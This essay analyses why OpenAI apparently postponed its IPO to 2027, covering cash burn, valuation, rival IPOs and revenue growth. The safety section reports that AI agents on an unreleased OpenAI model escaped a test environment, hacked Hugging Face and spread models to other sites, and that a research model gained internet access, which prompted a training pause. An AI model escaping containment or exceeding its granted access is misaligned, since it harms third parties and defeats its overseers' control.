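A rough estimate supports this. OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion, raised $122 billion in March and about $11 billion in the autumn, and spent about $7 billion on employees' shares. If it burns $45 billion this year, it will have about $120 billion left at the end of December. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027. The true balance may be well below $120 billion, since OpenAI has also bought startups and some of the money promised in March may not have arrived. But even half that amount would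 last through 2027. The need for capital is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to list eventually, but it does little to explain why the company would choose a particular quarter.

At $40 billion a year, OpenAI burns about $3.3 billion a month. The $30 billion it first wanted from the autumn round would have covered nine months, and the $11 billion it had received by November covers a little over three. This fits what a source told Bloomberg in September, that new money could let OpenAI postpone the listing by a quarter or two. Kitson reported that OpenAI also wanted a reserve in case its planned 2027 listing slipped.

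OpenAI gave up on a 2026 listing before it had trouble raising that money, so the trouble can't explain the decision. The title of the Radar Digital article links the two, as did several others in December. But Altman ruled out 2026 on September 11, four days before the first report of funding talks. Investors had started those talks, and demand for OpenAI's shares looked strong at the time. Rao (2026) noted in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, at the end of September, that OpenAI sought the $30 billion after saying it would delay the listing.

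Price was the reason most often given in June. According to Dina, relaying another site's account, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier debut at a lower valuation because he wanted $1 trillion, about 17% more than OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time. If OpenAI raised $60 billion by selling new shares, the buyers would get 6.6% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion and 5.7% at $1 trillion. Existing shareholders would keep the difference, worth almost $10 billion.

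That amount would cover only about three months of the gap between OpenAI's expected spending and income in 2027. Investors already pay for the growth they expect, so waiting raises the price only if the company does better than they expected or investors become more optimistic about the market.

A $1 trillion valuation was also probably not a firm condition. By mid-September investors were proposing $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI asked for at least $1.5 trillion in response. Either OpenAI raised its target as the offers rose, or something other than the price was delaying the listing.

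SpaceX's June IPO had given OpenAI a reason to be careful. It raised $85 billion by Ma's count, more than the $75 billion given elsewhere, probably because Ma included extra shares that the banks were allowed to sell. The shares jumped, valuing SpaceX at $1.8 trillion, and then quickly tumbled. The New York Times described this as a top consideration for OpenAI in late June.

The timing fits that account, since reports that OpenAI was leaning back towards 2027 appeared about two weeks after SpaceX's debut. In August, CNBC was still listing the uneven trading of SpaceX's stock among investors' concerns. OpenAI would be asking the same funds for a similar amount of money only months after SpaceX, and investors who had just lost money on one giant IPO might have wanted a discount on the next. SpaceX is still an odd guide to OpenAI's value, because it also launches rockets and most of its history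 has nothing to do with AI.

Wider market conditions had also worsened since January. Ma wrote in September that the war with Iran had escalated again over the summer, pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts. This probably made waiting more attractive, but nobody has reported that it was the deciding factor. The market was still open, and Anthropic raised a record amount in November, although its $1.5 trillion valuation was well below the $2 trillion first expected, as Newtalk reports.

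Anthropic's shares then followed a similar path to SpaceX's. By December 1 the company's value had slipped to about $1.4 trillion, according to Newtalk. OpenAI benefits from going second because it can see what investors will pay for a similar company and how long their enthusiasm lasts. Some executives had worried in January about Anthropic going first, but in August Friar told staff not to worry if it did, because "we are running our own race".

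### What is easier as a private company

OpenAI said in June that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but didn't name any. It may have been thinking of the demands on listed companies, which have to regularly disclose their cash burn and the risks of their products. OpenAI faces lawsuits over psychological harm that its chatbot allegedly caused. Listed companies also have to satisfy shareholders who focus on short-term results, which Nolan thought could interfere with OpenAI's mission.

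Altman said on a podcast in December 2025 that he wasn't excited about running a public company. The plan in January was for Fidji Simo to take over some of those duties, according to The Decoder, but Simo stepped back in July. No report links this to the timetable, but at a roadshow OpenAI would have had to explain to investors why it had just lost Simo as well as its chief operating officer and its revenue chief.

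In a leaked message in June, Altman made a more unusual argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. The faster that looked likely to happen, he wrote, the stronger the case for postponing an IPO could become, because nobody could be sure what the technology would do next or how society would change with it. A prospectus describes a company's business and risks to long-term investors. Executives who think that description could be out of date in six months will find it hard to write and might face lawsuits over what they left out.

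A company that fully accepted this argument for staying private might never list, because the argument gets stronger every quarter if AI keeps getting better at building AI. The cost of the necessary computing would rise too. But Altman told staff to expect an IPO within a year, which suggests that he saw rapid self-improvement as a possibility to keep in mind rather than the basis of the plan.

### Safety and the autumn pause

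Altman gave a different reason on September 11, in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief. He said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. When asked, he ruled out a 2026 listing, saying the company had a lot of work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate.

Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, connected Altman's comments with fears of catastrophe that had grown over the preceding days. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

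OpenAI also had its own security problems. During the summer, AI agents running on one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI's models then reportedly turned up on a dozen other websites. In *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, Shontell (2026) reports that Altman called the first incident the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. "It's all bad," he said of the wider set of incidents, though he resisted calling it a complete loss of control.

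Altman argued that OpenAI should stay private because it might have to act against its own commercial interests. He said the company had discussed pausing as models reach new levels of capability, and that it had put up with its complicated nonprofit structure for moments like this one. Shontell wrote in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) that she had the impression he would have "no problem standing up his investors" if AI development had to stop. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) also reported that he wanted safety, not business pressure, to set the pace.

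OpenAI could still legally pause after a listing, because the Foundation would still control the board. But a pause would be more painful, because the share price could drop within minutes, reducing the value of every employee's stock. Private investors can also punish a company, though more slowly, and OpenAI was about to ask them for $30 billion, so it was under financial pressure as a private company too.

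Nine days after the interview, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and came after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). When training resumed, its frontier models had no live internet access. If OpenAI had been heading for an autumn IPO, the pause would have fallen in the final weeks of preparation. The company would probably have had to add to its prospectus that it had stopped training its best models and didn't know for how long.

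The pause therefore makes Altman's concern look well founded, but it came too late to have caused the decision. It was also OpenAI's second pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on August 18. The next day Friar told staff that OpenAI might still list in 2026, so a pause did not by itself rule out an IPO that year. Something changed between August 19 and September 11, and the public alarm about safety is the most visible candidate.

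OpenAI still had time to list in 2026 when Altman decided to wait. Anthropic took only 24 days to go from its public S-1 to its first day of trading. At that speed, OpenAI could have published its prospectus as late as mid-November and started trading before Christmas, provided the SEC had finished its review.

Safety may not be the only reason for the delay. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, when reports gave the price and SpaceX as the reasons. Shontell writes that the first revelations about the rogue agents came out only weeks before the interview, so apparently after those reports. Safety is also a more flattering reason for a chief executive to give than waiting for a better price.

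Anthropic's behavior is harder to reconcile with Altman's argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities on September 12, the day Fortune published the interview, and listed the company ten weeks later. If the state of AI safety made it unwise for any leading AI company to sell shares that autumn, Amodei either disagreed or went ahead anyway. It may have mattered that the agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's model, not one of Anthropic's.

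That points to a less noble version of the safety argument, in which the incidents made OpenAI's shares harder to sell. Buyers would have wanted to know whether Hugging Face might sue, what regulators would do and whether similar incidents could happen again, and OpenAI could hardly have answered them in September. Altman's statement that the IPO would also depend on "what the moment is like in society with this technology" fits both versions equally well, and both could be true. On the available evidence, safety concerns most likely turned an existing preference for 2027 into a firm decision. Estrada was about right to say that they were "contributing" to the delay.

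### Whether the $40 billion run rate changed the date

Faster sales could have brought the listing forward. Six days after Bloomberg reported the $40 billion figure, Friar told staff that OpenAI could go public in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect". Friar's slides showed the run rate up 35% since the start of the quarter, according to PYMNTS. If the run rate was about $29 billion at the start of the quarter, a 35% increase would bring it to roughly $39 billion, close to Bloomberg's figure.

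On September 8, Friar publicly confirmed the July growth rates from Brockman's August memo at a Goldman Sachs conference, Estrada reported. Three days later, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. By the end of September, the run rate had grown by more than 70% in a single quarter. That seems like enough growth to count as any inflection Friar was waiting for, but the expected date did not move earlier.

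OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 for seven weeks before the August report and was still aiming for 2027 afterwards. At most, the revenue figures kept a 2026 listing possible for a few more weeks.

The effect on the price was much clearer. In August OpenAI was still using its March valuation of $852 billion, and by mid-September investors were proposing $1.2 trillion, 41% more. New models released in the same period may also have impressed investors, but revenue alone was enough to justify the higher offer by the standards of the previous round. Investors paid about 34 times the run rate in that round, and $1.2 trillion is 30 times the $40 billion run rate.

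Revenue growth made an early IPO easier to sell, but it may also have encouraged OpenAI to wait by strengthening its bargaining position. A company that can sell shares privately at a $1.2 trillion valuation has less need to list, and waiting lets it avoid publishing its losses for a few more months.

The advantage didn't last. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing in October and November, and investors who had proposed $1.2 trillion in September hesitated over $1.25 trillion in December. In September, OpenAI could turn down an IPO knowing that private investors were offering money on good terms. If private money stays scarce, another delay would use up its cash, and it might have to go public in the first half of 2027 at a price it would have refused in the summer. Brockman said yes in November when asked on stage whether OpenAI could go public the following year.
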